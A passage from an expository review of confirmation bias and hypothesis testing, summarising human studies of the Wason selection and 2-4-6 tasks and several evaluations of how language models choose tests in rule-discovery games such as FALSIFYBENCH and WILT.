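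The order of the cards depends on p and q both being rare. With P(p) = 0.5 and P(q) = 0.6, the not-q card provides 0.31 bits of information and the q card 0.09. Oaksford and Chater argue that people assume rarity by default because very few things belong to any one everyday category, such as tables, cars or gorillas. If so, people should turn over the not-q card more often when p is clearly common, and they did in an experiment by Kirby. Participants checked whether a computer had made mistakes in printing cards with a number from 0 to 1,000 on one side and a plus or minus on the other. When the rule covered only the number 0, 49% picked the not-q card, compared with 73% when it covered every number from 1 to 1,000.

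This defence of the usual choice works only if the cards are a sample from a larger set. If the rule is just about the four cards on the table, turning over the q card doesn't help, since nothing on its back could affect whether the rule is true. According to *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996), Laming objected that a correct Bayesian analysis agrees with logic. The revised model fitted 33 of the 34 experiments, but this is less impressive than it looks, because Oaksford and Chater estimated P(p) and P(q) from the choices themselves. Stahl and colleagues also found that the model fitted poorly when they looked at which combinations of cards people chose. Kirby's result seems the better evidence, because he set the probabilities in advance.

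The model can also explain matching. "Not 3" covers most numbers, so a rule that ends in "not 3" no longer has a rare q, and the 3 becomes the more informative of the two number cards. On this view, people who match may be choosing sensibly.

### Nine language models on the four-card task

In *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) gave language models 160 four-card problems. Half used rules of fact, such as that any card with a multiple of 3 on one side has a musical instrument on the other. The other half used deontic rules, which require or forbid something, such as "If it is sunny, then the guard is obliged to unlock the door." They left out rules that only permit something, because no card could break them. Each half was divided equally among rules with no "not", rules with a "not" in the "if" part, rules with a "not" in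 the "then" part, and rules with a "not" in both.

They tested nine open-weight models released in 2024 and 2025, including four reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked exactly the right two cards. The last two columns of the table show how often, for the rules of fact, the model picked the card that fits the "then" part, which is never needed. Confirmation bias predicts high numbers in both columns, while matching bias predicts them only when the rule names the card.

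| Model | Correct, deontic rules | Correct, rules of fact | Picked the unneeded "then" card when the rule named it | Picked it when the rule did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B (reasoning) | 68% | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| gpt-oss 120B (reasoning) | 100% | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| Qwen 3 14B (reasoning) | 98% | 53% | 28% | 30% |
| Qwen 3 32B (reasoning) | 99% | 60% | 18% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18% | 13% | 48% | 0% |
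| Gemma 3 12B | 59% | 29% | 30% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78% | 39% | 70% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 53% | 50% | 15% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 36% | 21% | 68% | 20% |

All nine models did better on deontic rules, as people do. Ragni and colleagues report that people chose correctly 64% of the time with deontic rules and 19% with abstract ones. This may not mean that people or models are better at testing hypotheses about duties. An inspector who checks whether drinkers are old enough takes the rule for granted and looks for people breaking it, and finding one does not make the rule false. Oaksford and Chater therefore model deontic versions of the task as using a rule rather than testing it, with a reward for catching violations.

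The five models without a reasoning stage mostly show matching. Gemma 3 27B is the clearest case. On rules of fact with no "not", it picked the named "then" card 90% of the time and never picked the card that could refute the rule, so it got all 20 problems wrong. With "not" in the "then" part, it picked the named card, which could now refute the rule, 95% of the time and got 18 or 19 of the 20 problems right. Prompting it to think step by step did not change any of these percentages. Some models also matched on deontic rules. Llama 3.3 70B picked the unneeded "then" card in 63% of the deontic problems that named it and in none of the others.

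An earlier study of the task, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), found fewer matching errors in models than in people. The models more often erred by picking the not-p card along with one of the "then" cards.

The reasoning models don't fit either explanation on rules of fact. Their typical mistake was to add a third card to the correct two, and the wording of the problems may be partly responsible. One rule was that if a card does not show a musical note, there is no word for a feeling on its other side, and the cards were a musical note, a percent sign, "Sad" and "Fast". The expected answer is the percent sign and "Sad", but both gpt-oss models also picked "Fast". The basic prompt, as Abe and colleagues print it, does not state that every card has a symbol on one side and a word on the other. Read literally, the rule therefore also applies to "Fast",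 which is not a musical note, and the three-card answer is correct. Oaksford and Stenning noticed the same ambiguity in 1992 in versions of the task for people. The ambiguity can't explain every extra card, since for some of the rules a literal reader would need all four cards, and the reasoning models seldom picked all four. Still, their scores on rules of fact probably understate how well they reason.

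### When the words of a claim choose the evidence

Suppose a verifier has to check the claim that every councillor who voted for a bicycle ban owns a car. It should look at the councillors who voted for the ban and at those who own no car. A verifier that matches the terms of the claim would look at those who voted for the ban and those who own cars, but a car owner cannot disprove the claim, whichever way they voted. If the claim were that no councillor who voted for the ban owns a car, the same two searches would be right. This verifier would check denials well and assertions badly, and on a benchmark made up only of assertions its behaviour would look like confirmation bias.

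Matching would do the most harm when the property in the claim is common. If nearly all councillors own cars, the quickest check is to find the two or three who don't and see how they voted, but matching would miss them because they aren't mentioned in the claim.

The distinction also affects the remedy. Telling a verifier to look for counter-evidence might help if it looks for confirming cases. If it follows the wording of the claim instead, it may need the counter-evidence named, for example by restating the claim as the equivalent "every councillor who does not own a car did not vote for the ban". Abe and colleagues did not test restated claims, but a quarter of their rules had this double-negative form. On the double-negative rules of fact, Gemma 3 27B picked the "then" card that could refute the rule 65% of the time, but it never did so on the plain rules. It also picked the wrong "if"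 card on 45% of these double-negative rules, so the restatement would have to accompany the original claim, not replace it.

Picking from four visible cards is much easier than searching, where the verifier has to think of the not-q case itself. A keyword search tool also favors results that match the words in the query. If a search agent's queries repeat the name in a planted answer, the agent may be trying to confirm the answer, or may only be reusing the words in front of it. Giving the agent the same name in a denial ("Corvane did not write the tables") would help to tell these apart, because an agent trying to confirm the denial should start searching for other authors.

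## Eleven models looking for a hidden number rule

Unlike the four-card task, the 2-4-6 game requires a model to think up its own cases. Jhaveri and colleagues adapted the game for language models and counted how often each model tested a triple that should fail if its guess was right.

Each game, or episode, starts with three whole numbers between −99 and 100 that fit the target rule. The model states a guess at the rule and proposes a triple to test, and the program replies "yes" or "no". This repeats for 45 tests. Unlike Wason's students, the models must state a guess before every test, so that each test can be compared with a guess, and the program never tells them whether a guess is right.

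The target rules come in sets of four. A language model wrote the sets, and the researchers replaced one rule in each set with a pattern that people had often named in earlier studies, such as "all prime numbers". Every episode begins with a triple that fits all four rules in its set. For example, −1, −21, −81 fits "all end in 1", "the third number is the smallest", "all negative" and "descending", and each of these rules is the target in one episode. With four sets, five starting triples per set and four targets per triple, there are 80 episodes.

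An episode counts as solved if another language model judges that any of the tested model's guesses matches the target rule. This is generous, because a model gets credit even if it names the right rule and then drops it.

To classify a test, a second language model turns the latest guess into a short Python function, and the program runs that function on the proposed triple. If the guess is "both gaps are positive and the second is larger", the function returns "true" for 1-2-4, so that test counts as compatible, and "false" for 1-3-5, so that test counts as incompatible. Each model's ratio of incompatible to compatible tests pools all 80 episodes, and in solved episodes the count stops at the first correct guess. One of the researchers checked 200 classifications by hand and disagreed with three.

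The ratio is also meaningful only if a stated guess reflects a settled hypothesis. When the researchers made Qwen3-8B restate its guess ten times from the same point in a game, the new guesses agreed with the original 82% of the time.

### An episode worked by hand

In this invented episode, the target is "all negative" and the starting triple is −1, −21, −81.

| Round | Guess | Test | Does the test fit the guess? | Answer |
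|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | descending | −5, −10, −20 | yes | yes |
| 2 | descending | −20, −10, −5 | no | yes |
| 3 | all negative | | | |

The first test is a positive test. Its "yes" rules out "all end in 1" but is consistent with "descending". The second is a negative test, and its "yes" refutes both "descending" and "the third number is the smallest". The third guess is right, so the final count is one incompatible test and one compatible test, a ratio of 1.

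Suppose the model had instead tried 9, 4, 2 in the second round. These numbers descend, so this would have been another positive test. But they are not negative, so the answer would have been "no", which would have refuted the same two rules. The model would have learned just as much, with a ratio of 0.

### What the models did

The experiment tested eight models, all from 2024 or 2025. They count as eleven because the researchers ran three Qwen3 models both with and without reasoning. The last two columns of the table show how many of the 80 episodes each model solved with its first guess, before any testing, and how many it solved later.

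| Model | Ratio | Solved | With the first guess | After testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without reasoning** | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | 6% | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.72 | 23% | 14 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.50 | 33% | 18 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.37 | 21% | 4 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 11% | 9 | 0 |
| **With reasoning** | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 21% | 7 | 10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.19 | 34% | 10 | 17 |
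| Qwen3-32B | 0.14 | 41% | 12 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.32 | 35% | 6 | 22 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.36 | 50% | 9 | 31 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.66 | 73% | 7 | 51 |

Every ratio is below 1, so every model mostly tested triples that fitted its guess. Negative tests made up between 12% and 42% of the total. Testing never helped GPT-4o find the rule. It named the rule immediately in nine episodes and failed to find it in the other 71, despite running more than 3,000 tests.

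The reasoning models solved between 48% and 92% of the episodes whose target was a number property, such as primes or cubes, but between 0% and 40% of those about signs, such as "all negative". One reason for the difference may be that the starting triple makes some properties easy to notice. A model that sees −27, 8, 27 can easily think of cubes, which helps if cubes are the target but is misleading if the target is "exactly two odd numbers".

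The instructions may also have made the sign rules harder to find. They warn that the rule does not concern absolute magnitude, and give "all numbers above (or below) 50" as an example of an excluded rule. "All positive" means all numbers above 0, so a model could reasonably have ruled it out. But the warning can't be the whole explanation, because most of the reasoning models did far better on sign rules under a reworded prompt that kept it.

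### Whether negative tests explain success

Jhaveri and colleagues report that success rises with the ratio, both among models that reason and among those that don't. Their correlations combine the runs in the table with runs under two prompts that encourage negative tests, so part of the pattern comes from the prompts. For the runs in the table alone, the correlation is about 0.90 for the six with reasoning and 0.56 for the five without.

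There are very few data points, and removing one model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, lowers the 0.90 correlation to 0.60. Across all eleven runs, the correlation is 0.30, but it is slightly negative without Gemini. A generally stronger model might also both choose more varied tests and draw better conclusions from the answers. The ratio would then rise with success without causing it.

Comparing the same model with and without reasoning removes some of these differences, and the pattern reverses. All three Qwen3 models solved more episodes with reasoning, and all three ran a smaller share of negative tests. Qwen3-32B went from solving 33% of episodes to 41%, while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The gain came from episodes it solved after testing, which rose from 8 to 21, while those it solved with its first guess fell from 18 to 12. Jhaveri and colleagues also conclude that less confirmation bias does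 not explain the gains from reasoning.

One possible explanation is that reasoning helps a model work out which rules fit all the answers so far. Another is that a reasoning model chooses better positive tests, such as 9, 4, 2 in the worked episode, which fits "descending" but not "all negative". The ratio records only whether a triple fits the stated guess, so it can't show which rival rule the triple was meant to test.

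Mistakes may also raise the ratio for the models without reasoning. These models write only a few words per turn, and if one mistakenly proposes a triple that doesn't fit its own guess, the program counts it as a negative test. Jhaveri and colleagues did not count how many negative tests were deliberate.

Each ratio largely describes how a model tests when it is stuck, because most of the tests behind it come from episodes the model never solved. A failed episode contributes all 45 of its tests, while a solved one contributes about ten. Failed episodes supplied about 60% of the tests for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 86% for Qwen3-32B with reasoning.

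Comparing each model's solved and failed episodes is fairer. Gemini-2.5-Pro had a ratio of 0.85 in solved episodes and 0.56 in failed ones, and QwQ-32B had 0.66 and 0.31. But Qwen3-14B with reasoning had a lower ratio in solved episodes (0.13) than in failed ones (0.19). Of the ten runs that allow the comparison, six had a higher ratio in solved episodes and four had a lower one. This is modest evidence that negative tests help, and it comes mostly from the larger models. The solved episodes may also have had easier targets.

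### Whether the target rules are broad enough

Klayman and Ha's objection to Wason also applies to this experiment, and Jhaveri and colleagues base their reply on the breadth of their target rules.

The 16 target rules are broad on average, covering 31% of the eight million possible triples of numbers from −99 to 100. "At least one odd number" covers 87.5%. The narrow exceptions are "all end in 1", "all prime" and "all cubes", which each cover 0.2% or less.

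Positive tests can still be useful when the target is broad, because a narrow guess can lie partly outside the target. The table shows how often a randomly chosen test would refute the guess "descending" for each of the other rules in its set.

| Target rule | Share of triples it covers | Positive test refutes "descending" | Negative test refutes "descending" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the third number is the smallest | 33.6% | 0% | 20.5% |
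| all negative | 12.1% | 88.1% | 12.2% |
| all end in 1 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Only the first target matches Wason's situation, since the third number of a descending triple is always the smallest. For the other two, a random positive test is far more likely to expose the mistake. The sets include rules about order, signs, odd and even numbers, and other properties, so a guess and a target will often overlap without either containing the other.

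Jhaveri and colleagues print a short example that shows the same thing. The target is "all even", the starting triple is 12, −36, −36, and the model guesses that the second and third numbers are equal. It tests 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6, gets a "yes" both times, and keeps its guess. As in Wason's game, the target is broader than the guess (here it covers 25 times as many triples), but a positive test such as 3, 5, 5 would have got a "no". A random positive test would refute this guess 75% of the time, compared with 12% for a random negative test. The model failed because both of its tests used only even numbers, as the starting triple did.

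A model with a low ratio may therefore need to test cases that don't fit its guess, or it may need to test more varied cases that do. Jhaveri and colleagues do not report how varied the positive tests were, so it's unclear how often a better positive test would have been enough.

A related check tested whether a model succeeds just because it favours the right rules from the start. The three Qwen3 models, with reasoning on, received a list of 12 rules that fitted the starting triple and were told that each was equally likely. They had four tests and five guesses. Their ratios were 0.55, 0.87 and 1.00, compared with 0.14 to 0.19 in the main game.

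That is roughly how a tester with a complete list of possible rules should behave, by Perfors and Navarro's argument. The models' usual preference for positive tests may come partly from not having thought of the rival rules. The comparison is rough because these episodes were also much shorter and used a different mix of rules. The models solved 69% to 79% of the episodes, but guessing five different rules from a list of 12 would succeed 42% of the time without any tests.

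### Other rule games and newer models

Jhaveri and colleagues expanded on WILT, a number game from 2024. WILT has 50 target rules and no starting triple. A model can test up to 30 triples but gets only one guess. The best model found little more than a quarter of the rules.

WILT also separated choosing tests from interpreting them by giving one model the results of another model's tests. OpenAI's o1-mini named 19 of the 50 rules from tests that a version of GPT-4o had chosen, more than any model named from its own tests. A model can evidently be good at working out a rule from test results but poor at choosing the tests.

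In one WILT game, the hidden rule was that the numbers never increase from left to right. OpenAI's o1-preview guessed that all three numbers had to be equal. It tried five triples that fit this guess, such as 2, 2, 2, and got "yes" each time. It also tried two negative tests, meaning triples that didn't fit the guess, and got "no" for both. It then submitted the guess, which was wrong, with 21 tests unused. Because the guess was too narrow, only a negative test could have refuted it, but the two it tried, 1, 1, 2 and 1, 2, 3, both contained an increase and so broke the real rule too. Trying 3, 2, 1 would have revealed the mistake. A count of negative tests would have made the model's testing look fairly balanced.

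Numberwang, a small pilot, tested eleven models from 2024 on ten hidden rules about lists of whole numbers. The models found about one rule on average, and the best found four. The experimenters attributed many of the failures to confirmation bias, even though their prompt had warned against it. They also saw models add special cases to a guess when an answer contradicted it, which is a fault in revising a hypothesis, not in choosing a test. They based both observations on reading the games and did not count positive and negative tests.

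Models from late 2025 do much better at a card game called Eleusis. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had 15 models play it. The player plays one card at a time from a hand of 12, and the program accepts or rejects each card according to a secret rule, such as "only spades" or "alternating colours". GPT 5.2 Pro solved 97% of its rounds. The results show when models stopped testing but not how they chose their cards, and Hugging Face leaves the question of confirmation bias for later work.

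Most models committed to a rule too early. When they gave their current guess an 80% chance of being right, it was often right only about 20% of the time. GPT 5.2 Pro committed too late, typically waiting 4.6 turns after finding the right rule. Scores on one pair of rules suggest that rare properties are easier to find, as Perfors and Navarro's argument implies. Models averaged 25 points on "only spades" and 20 on "no spades", although the two rules are equally simple.

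Models have since improved very quickly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules the player has to work out by acting. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, and described games in which a model settled on a wrong idea and kept to it. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100% for GPT-6.2 and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. The ratios of 0.14 to 0.72 therefore come from models far weaker at this kind of discovery than the best current ones. High scores don't show whether the newer models run more negative tests or just make better use of positive ones. Answering that requires a record of each guess and test, which *FALSIFYBENCH* provides for 12 models in a game about categories of words.

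## Twelve models looking for a hidden category

In *FALSIFYBENCH*, which Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi published in 2026, the hidden rule is a category of things, not a pattern in numbers. The model sees three items that share a property (for example, a relay, a primary coil and a solenoid) and has 20 turns to name it. On each turn, the model either tests three new items and learns whether all of them have the property, or guesses the property and learns whether the guess is right. It can continue after a wrong guess. This feedback on guesses makes the task closer to Wason's original experiment than the number game of Jhaveri and colleagues, where guesses get no reply.

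### Why the first guess is usually too narrow

The researchers took their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy from broad categories to narrow ones. The target is always one of five broad categories: animal, artifact, body part, food or plant. The three starting items come from a narrower category inside the target. For example, the relay, coil and solenoid are electrical devices, and the target is "artifact", meaning anything people have made.

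A model that sees these three items will probably guess something like "devices with coils". Every device with a coil is an artifact, so only a test of something without a coil can show that the target is wider than the guess. The 2-4-6 game has the same structure, and Klayman and Ha note that Wason designed it that way to show how seeking confirmation can mislead.

Some games start further from the target than others. The researchers drew equally on categories up to four levels below the target, such as birds, and on categories further down, such as Old World vultures. A model that starts with three vultures can widen its guess one level at a time, to birds of prey, then birds, then vertebrates. It can also test a worm, a whale and a beetle, and get most of the way to the target in one turn.

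### The model that gives the feedback

A language model also acts as the judge. Each of the 12 models in the study took both roles and played 100 games. The judge receives the target and the player's latest items or guess, but not the earlier turns.

Human annotators checked one test and one guess from each game and found that the judges were usually right. Games with a known judging error had about 11.5% lower odds of success, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. Wrong feedback on the unchecked turns could also have decided some games.

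After each test, the judge also reads the player's hypothesis and reasons and labels the test, which doesn't affect play. The test is positive if the player expected all three items to fit the hypothesis, and negative if the player expected at least one to fail. Jhaveri and colleagues had a program compare each test with the guess, but here the label depends on how the judge interprets the player's intention and on the player stating a hypothesis that it actually holds.

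One of GPT-5.2-Chat's successful games shows why that matters. The target was "body part", and the starting items were a thermoreceptor, a lateral line (a sense organ in fish) and a third eye. On turn 4 the model guessed sensory organs or receptors, which the judge rejected. On turn 6 it tested a heart, a kidney and a lung, got a "yes", and then guessed correctly. But its stated hypothesis for that test was that the items had to be involved in sensory perception, nearly the same idea the judge had just rejected. The test was negative under that hypothesis, but the same three organs would have been a positive test if the model had written "body parts".

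### Positive tests and success

GPT-5.2-Chat solved 75% of its games, and only 27.3% of its tests were positive. When it succeeded, it took 5.6 turns on average, while most of the other models took between 8 and 11. Among the instruction-tuned models, which answer without a long chain of reasoning, the share of positive tests ranged from 66% to 82%, and the best of them solved 41% of its games. Across all 12 models, those with a higher share of positive tests generally solved fewer games (rank correlation −0.78).

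GPT-5.2-Chat ran about 2.7 negative tests for every positive one. In the number game, where the comparable measure is the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests, no model exceeded 0.72. The instruction-tuned models ran about 0.2 to 0.5 negative tests for every positive one, much like the older models in the number game. The two measures are not identical, but the difference in definition alone can't explain GPT-5.2-Chat's much higher ratio.

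Reasoning also seems to have a different effect here. The three Qwen3 models in the number game ran a smaller share of negative tests when they reasoned, whereas the reasoning models in *FALSIFYBENCH* generally ran a larger share than the instruction-tuned ones. But the *FALSIFYBENCH* comparison is between separate models that also differ in age, size and training, so reasoning may not be the cause.

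The correlation with success has the same weakness, but comparing the games a model solved with those it failed avoids it. In the games GPT-5.2-Chat solved, 20% of its tests were positive, compared with 50% in those it failed. For GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 17% and 53%.

The researchers also fitted a regression to all 1,200 games that gives each model its own baseline rate of success. For a typical model and a game with no known judging error, its coefficients imply the following chances:

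| Share of positive tests | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 20% | 75% |
| 50% | 47% |
| 80% | 20% |

These comparisons still don't account for the difficulty of the target category. "Artifact" was by far the hardest. Most models solved 30% or fewer of the artifact games, while GPT-5.2-Chat solved every game about animals. Positive tests were also most common in artifact games. Since a model's failed games will include many of these, some of the gap between wins and losses would appear even if negative tests didn't help. The regression doesn't include the target category, so it doesn't remove this effect.

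The researchers suggest that artifacts are hard because they have so little in common. The starting items might be guitars, warships or blankets, and the next wider category isn't obvious. If so, models may keep running positive tests in these games because they can't generate a wider category to try.

### Counting refutations turn by turn

For every test, the researchers had another model, GPT-5-Mini, compare the player's hypothesis with the target and label it with one of Klayman and Ha's five relations. For nearly all of the models, the hypothesis was too narrow on more than half of the turns, as the design intended. The exception was GPT-5.2-Chat, whose hypotheses were too narrow less often and overlapped with the target more often.

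The researchers used these labels to count how often a test refuted the player's current hypothesis. This happened in 59.2% of GPT-OSS-20B's tests, 53.4% of GPT-OSS-120B's and 49.5% of GPT-5.2-Chat's. Meta's Llama-4-Maverick had the lowest rate, 18.0%, and 81.8% of its tests were positive.

The share of refutations has a rank correlation of −0.94 with the share of positive tests. The design almost guarantees a strong correlation, because a positive test can't refute a hypothesis that is too narrow. This correlation confirms that the games work as planned, but it isn't separate evidence that negative tests lead a model to the answer, since a refutation helps only if the next hypothesis is better.

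### A game lost with mostly negative tests

The researchers print one of GPT-5.2-Chat's failures in full, the game that started with the relay, the coil and the solenoid. The table gives the main turns up to turn 16.

| Turn | Hypothesis | Items tested | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | components with coils | capacitor, resistor, diode | yes |
| 3 | electrical components | gear, spring, pulley | yes |
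| 4 | physical objects | happiness, freedom, velocity | no |
| 5 | physical objects | (guess) | wrong |
| 6 | words of two syllables | apple, mountain, table | no |
| 10 | man-made parts of engineered systems | rock, tree, river | no |
| 11 | man-made parts of engineered systems | (guess) | wrong |
| 12 | words with the letter "o" | chair, car, computer | yes |
| 13 | words with the letter "o" | (guess) | wrong |
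| 14 | machines and devices | desk, sofa, lamp | yes |
| 15 | non-living things | cat, dog, bird | no |
| 16 | non-living things | (guess) | wrong |

The model's negative tests on turns 2 and 3 each got a "yes", which showed that coils and then electricity were irrelevant. But on turn 4 its hypothesis became too broad, since physical objects include rocks and trees as well as artifacts. A positive test such as three stones would have refuted it, but the model tested three abstract nouns, got the "no" it expected, and made a wrong guess. It repeated the mistake on turn 15, when it tested three animals against "non-living things" and then guessed that too.

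The model ran 14 tests over the whole game, and the judge labelled nine of them negative. By those labels, seven of the 14 tests refuted the hypothesis the model held at the time, which is about its average rate of refutation. The tests on turns 4 and 15 lower the model's confirmation bias score in the benchmark's statistics, even though the model needed a positive test both times.

The researchers acknowledge that negative tests are not always better, but cite the turn-by-turn labels as evidence that they usually were in these games. That is a fair defence of using the benchmark to measure whether models use negative tests when they need them. The benchmark can't show that models overuse positive tests in general, because the researchers built every game to start with a guess that is too narrow. A model that always tested outside its own guess, whatever the evidence, would do well on this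 measure.

Games of the opposite kind would help settle the question. Suppose the target were "vertebrate" and the starting items were a trout, an eagle and a wolf. Many players would first guess "animal". A negative test, such as an oak, a spoon and a cloud, would get a "no" and leave that guess standing. A positive test, such as a worm, a beetle and an octopus, would also get a "no", but this would refute the guess. A model that runs mostly positive tests in these games and mostly negative tests in the other kind would be adapting to the problem. If it runs mostly positive tests in both, it would have a fixed habit.

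### Failures that come from poor hypotheses

Some of the hypotheses in the lost game needed no test. "Solenoid" has three syllables, so the starting items already ruled out two-syllable words. "Relay" has no "o", which ruled out the turn 12 hypothesis that the words contained that letter. "Chair" and "car" have no "o" either, so the "yes" on that turn refuted the hypothesis again, but the model then guessed it anyway, claiming that all three words contained the letter.

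By turn 14, the model had enough evidence to find the answer. Furniture, vehicles, tools and electronics had all received a "yes", and natural objects a "no". On turn 11 it had come close with man-made parts of engineered systems, but it never tried man-made things in general. Getting only one reply for three items probably made this harder. For example, a table is an artifact, but the model couldn't learn that from turn 6 because the other two items, an apple and a mountain, are not.

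Models often turned to rules about spelling in games they failed. The researchers searched the hypotheses for words such as "syllable", "vowel" and "letter", and found at least one match in 23 of GPT-5.2-Chat's 25 failures and in 97.6% of failures by GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Weaker models also proposed such rules in many of their successful games. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 62.0% of its failures and 47.6% of its successes, a difference that was not statistically significant.

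Hypotheses that overlapped with the target were also more common in failed games. For GPT-5.2-Chat, their share of turns was 27 percentage points higher in failed games than in successful ones. This partly measures the same thing, because a rule about spelling will usually fit some members of the target category and some things outside it.

It is less clear that the drift to spelling causes failure. A failed game normally lasts 20 turns, while GPT-5.2-Chat's successful games lasted fewer than six on average, so the model has far more chances to mention a letter or a syllable in a failed game. In the printed game, the model tried syllables only after the judge had rejected its best idea. The game may already have been going badly, and the model may have turned to spelling because it had run out of ideas about meaning.

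Models also differed in how readily they guessed. Llama-4-Maverick averaged 6.9 guesses per game and seems to have relied on the judge to reject hypotheses it could have tested itself. A rejection shows that a hypothesis is wrong, but not whether it is too narrow or too broad. Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, averaged only 0.89 guesses, so it made none in at least 11 of its 100 games. The researchers found that some of the stronger models reached the right rule but then abandoned it or ran out of turns before guessing it.

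Models can also go wrong by adding conditions that the evidence doesn't require. In the card game that Hugging Face ran, one secret rule was that ranks come in pairs, such as two sixes and then two nines. Claude Haiku 4.5 noticed the pairs, but its hypothesis also required spades and diamonds to alternate and limited how often each rank could appear. The accepted cards did alternate between those suits, but they already included three nines, one more than the hypothesis allowed. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B tended to overcomplicate the most, with hypotheses typically 1.32 and 1.15 times as complex as the true rule. The same two models refuted their own hypotheses most often in *FALSIFYBENCH*.

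Complicated wording can also make it hard to see what a hypothesis covers. In *WILT*, the earlier number game (Banatt, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), one true rule was that the product of the three numbers is odd. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's final guess was that each number must be a positive whole number, a power of two, and either divisible by three or equal to 1. No power of two is divisible by three, so only the triple 1, 1, 1 fits this guess.

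### Separating poor tests from poor hypotheses

The share of negative tests doesn't measure how well a test distinguishes between rival rules. *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) measures this more directly, in a game about small scenes of coloured blocks, wedges and pyramids. The player starts with one scene that fits a hidden rule and one that doesn't. It then builds new scenes, predicts whether each one fits, and may guess the rule after a correct prediction. If the guess is wrong, the player gets a counterexample. The game ends once the player has seen 30 scenes.

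The researchers replaced the pictures with exact written descriptions to remove errors of vision. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra then found the rule in 58.6% of games, up from 33.6% with pictures. A search program given the vocabulary of the rules found it in 96.4%. Errors of vision therefore explain only part of the model's failures, and the rest must come from its hypotheses, its tests or both.

The tests were part of the problem. The search program chose scenes with an average expected information gain of 0.54 bits, compared with 0.39 for randomly generated scenes. Three agents that used GPT-5.6 Terra to propose scenes all did worse than random, with the best at 0.25 bits. One reason may be that they often repeated scenes or reused earlier ones. The player learns nothing new from a repeated scene, whether it is a positive or a negative test.

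One of the three agents kept a list of weighted hypotheses and used it to choose among ten candidate scenes, but its choices were not consistently more informative than scenes the model proposed directly. *Playing ZendoWorld* suggests that the candidates and the hypotheses may both have been too poor or too similar. If every hypothesis on the list is wrong in the same way, a test that distinguishes between them may still not reveal the true rule.

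## Prompting and training models to test against their own guess

Tweney, Doherty and colleagues (1980) tried to improve how players of the 2-4-6 game tested their guesses by telling them to try to prove those guesses wrong. Players followed the instruction easily but did not find the rule any more efficiently, even when the experimenters waited until they had a firm guess before suggesting that they try to refute it. Performance got worse when the experimenters taught players to consider several rival hypotheses at every step.

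In a fourth experiment, a small change to the problem worked much better. Players had to find two rules, one for triples called DAX and one for triples called MED. DAX triples had increasing numbers, as in Wason's game, and MED triples were all the others, so the task was logically the same. *Contrast-Class Cues and Dual Goal Facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 Task* (Gale and Ball, 2005) reports that about 20% of people solve the standard game at their first announcement, while studies of the two-rule version commonly find success rates above 60%.

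### Why a second rule helps people

Klayman and Ha point out that people in the two-rule game made even fewer negative tests than usual. Players treated DAX and MED as separate hypotheses and looked for examples of each. Suppose a player thinks that DAX triples rise by equal steps and MED triples rise by unequal steps. The player tries 2-4-10, expecting another MED triple, but is told it is DAX. This result refutes both guesses, even though the player was only looking for confirmation.

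Gorman, Stafford and Goman (1987), in *Disconfirmation and Dual Hypotheses*, saw the same behaviour with a harder rule, under which a triple was DAX if its three numbers were all different. When the task had two named rules, DAX and MED, 88% of players found the DAX rule, compared with 21% in the ordinary version. Players looked for examples of MED, which forced them to find the limits of the DAX rule.

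Gale and Ball tested what makes the second rule useful. All 43 students in their experiment played the two-rule game, tried ten triples and had one guess. Some saw 6-4-2 as an example of MED, and the rest saw 4-4-4. Of the students who saw 6-4-2, 74% found the rule, compared with 20% of those who saw 4-4-4. Nobody found it without trying at least one descending triple. The names of the rules seem to matter less, since in a related experiment, *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 task*, two rules helped even when the labels were just "fits" and "does not fit".

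A descending triple can't refute the guess "goes up by two", so if trying one helps, it is probably because the player notices that the order of the numbers might matter. The player then has a better hypothesis, although the test has not eliminated the old one.

### Testing the opposite of each feature

Branchini, Burro and Bianchi (2023), in *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process*, taught people to look for contrasts of this kind. The training used shapes, so that it would not give away anything about numbers. Participants learned to list the features that three shapes share, such as straight sides, and to test each feature by proposing shapes with the opposite one, such as curved sides. If the new shapes still fit the rule, the feature is irrelevant. Applied to 2-4-6, the method might go like this:

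| Feature of 2-4-6 | Opposite | Test | Answer | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even numbers | odd numbers | 3-5-7 | yes | evenness is irrelevant |
| equal steps | unequal steps | 2-4-10 | yes | the size of the steps is irrelevant |
| ascending | descending | 6-4-2 | no | order may matter |

The method starts from the example, not from the player's guess, so the player doesn't have to want to refute anything.

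Each participant had three chances to announce the rule. Of the 60 people with training, 78% found it, compared with 37% of the 60 without. Almost all of the difference came from the first announcement, when 27 people with training and three without were right. At some point, 95% of the people with training tried a descending triple, compared with 60% of the others.

The training might have worked just by making people list the features of 2-4-6. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason’s rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) checked this by adding a group of 60 who listed features but not their opposites, and only 38% of them found the rule. People who used opposites tried fewer triples before each announcement than people with no training, but their triples were more varied. The other two groups have the same sizes and success rates as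 in the 2023 study, so the two studies may share participants, and it is safer to count them as one result.

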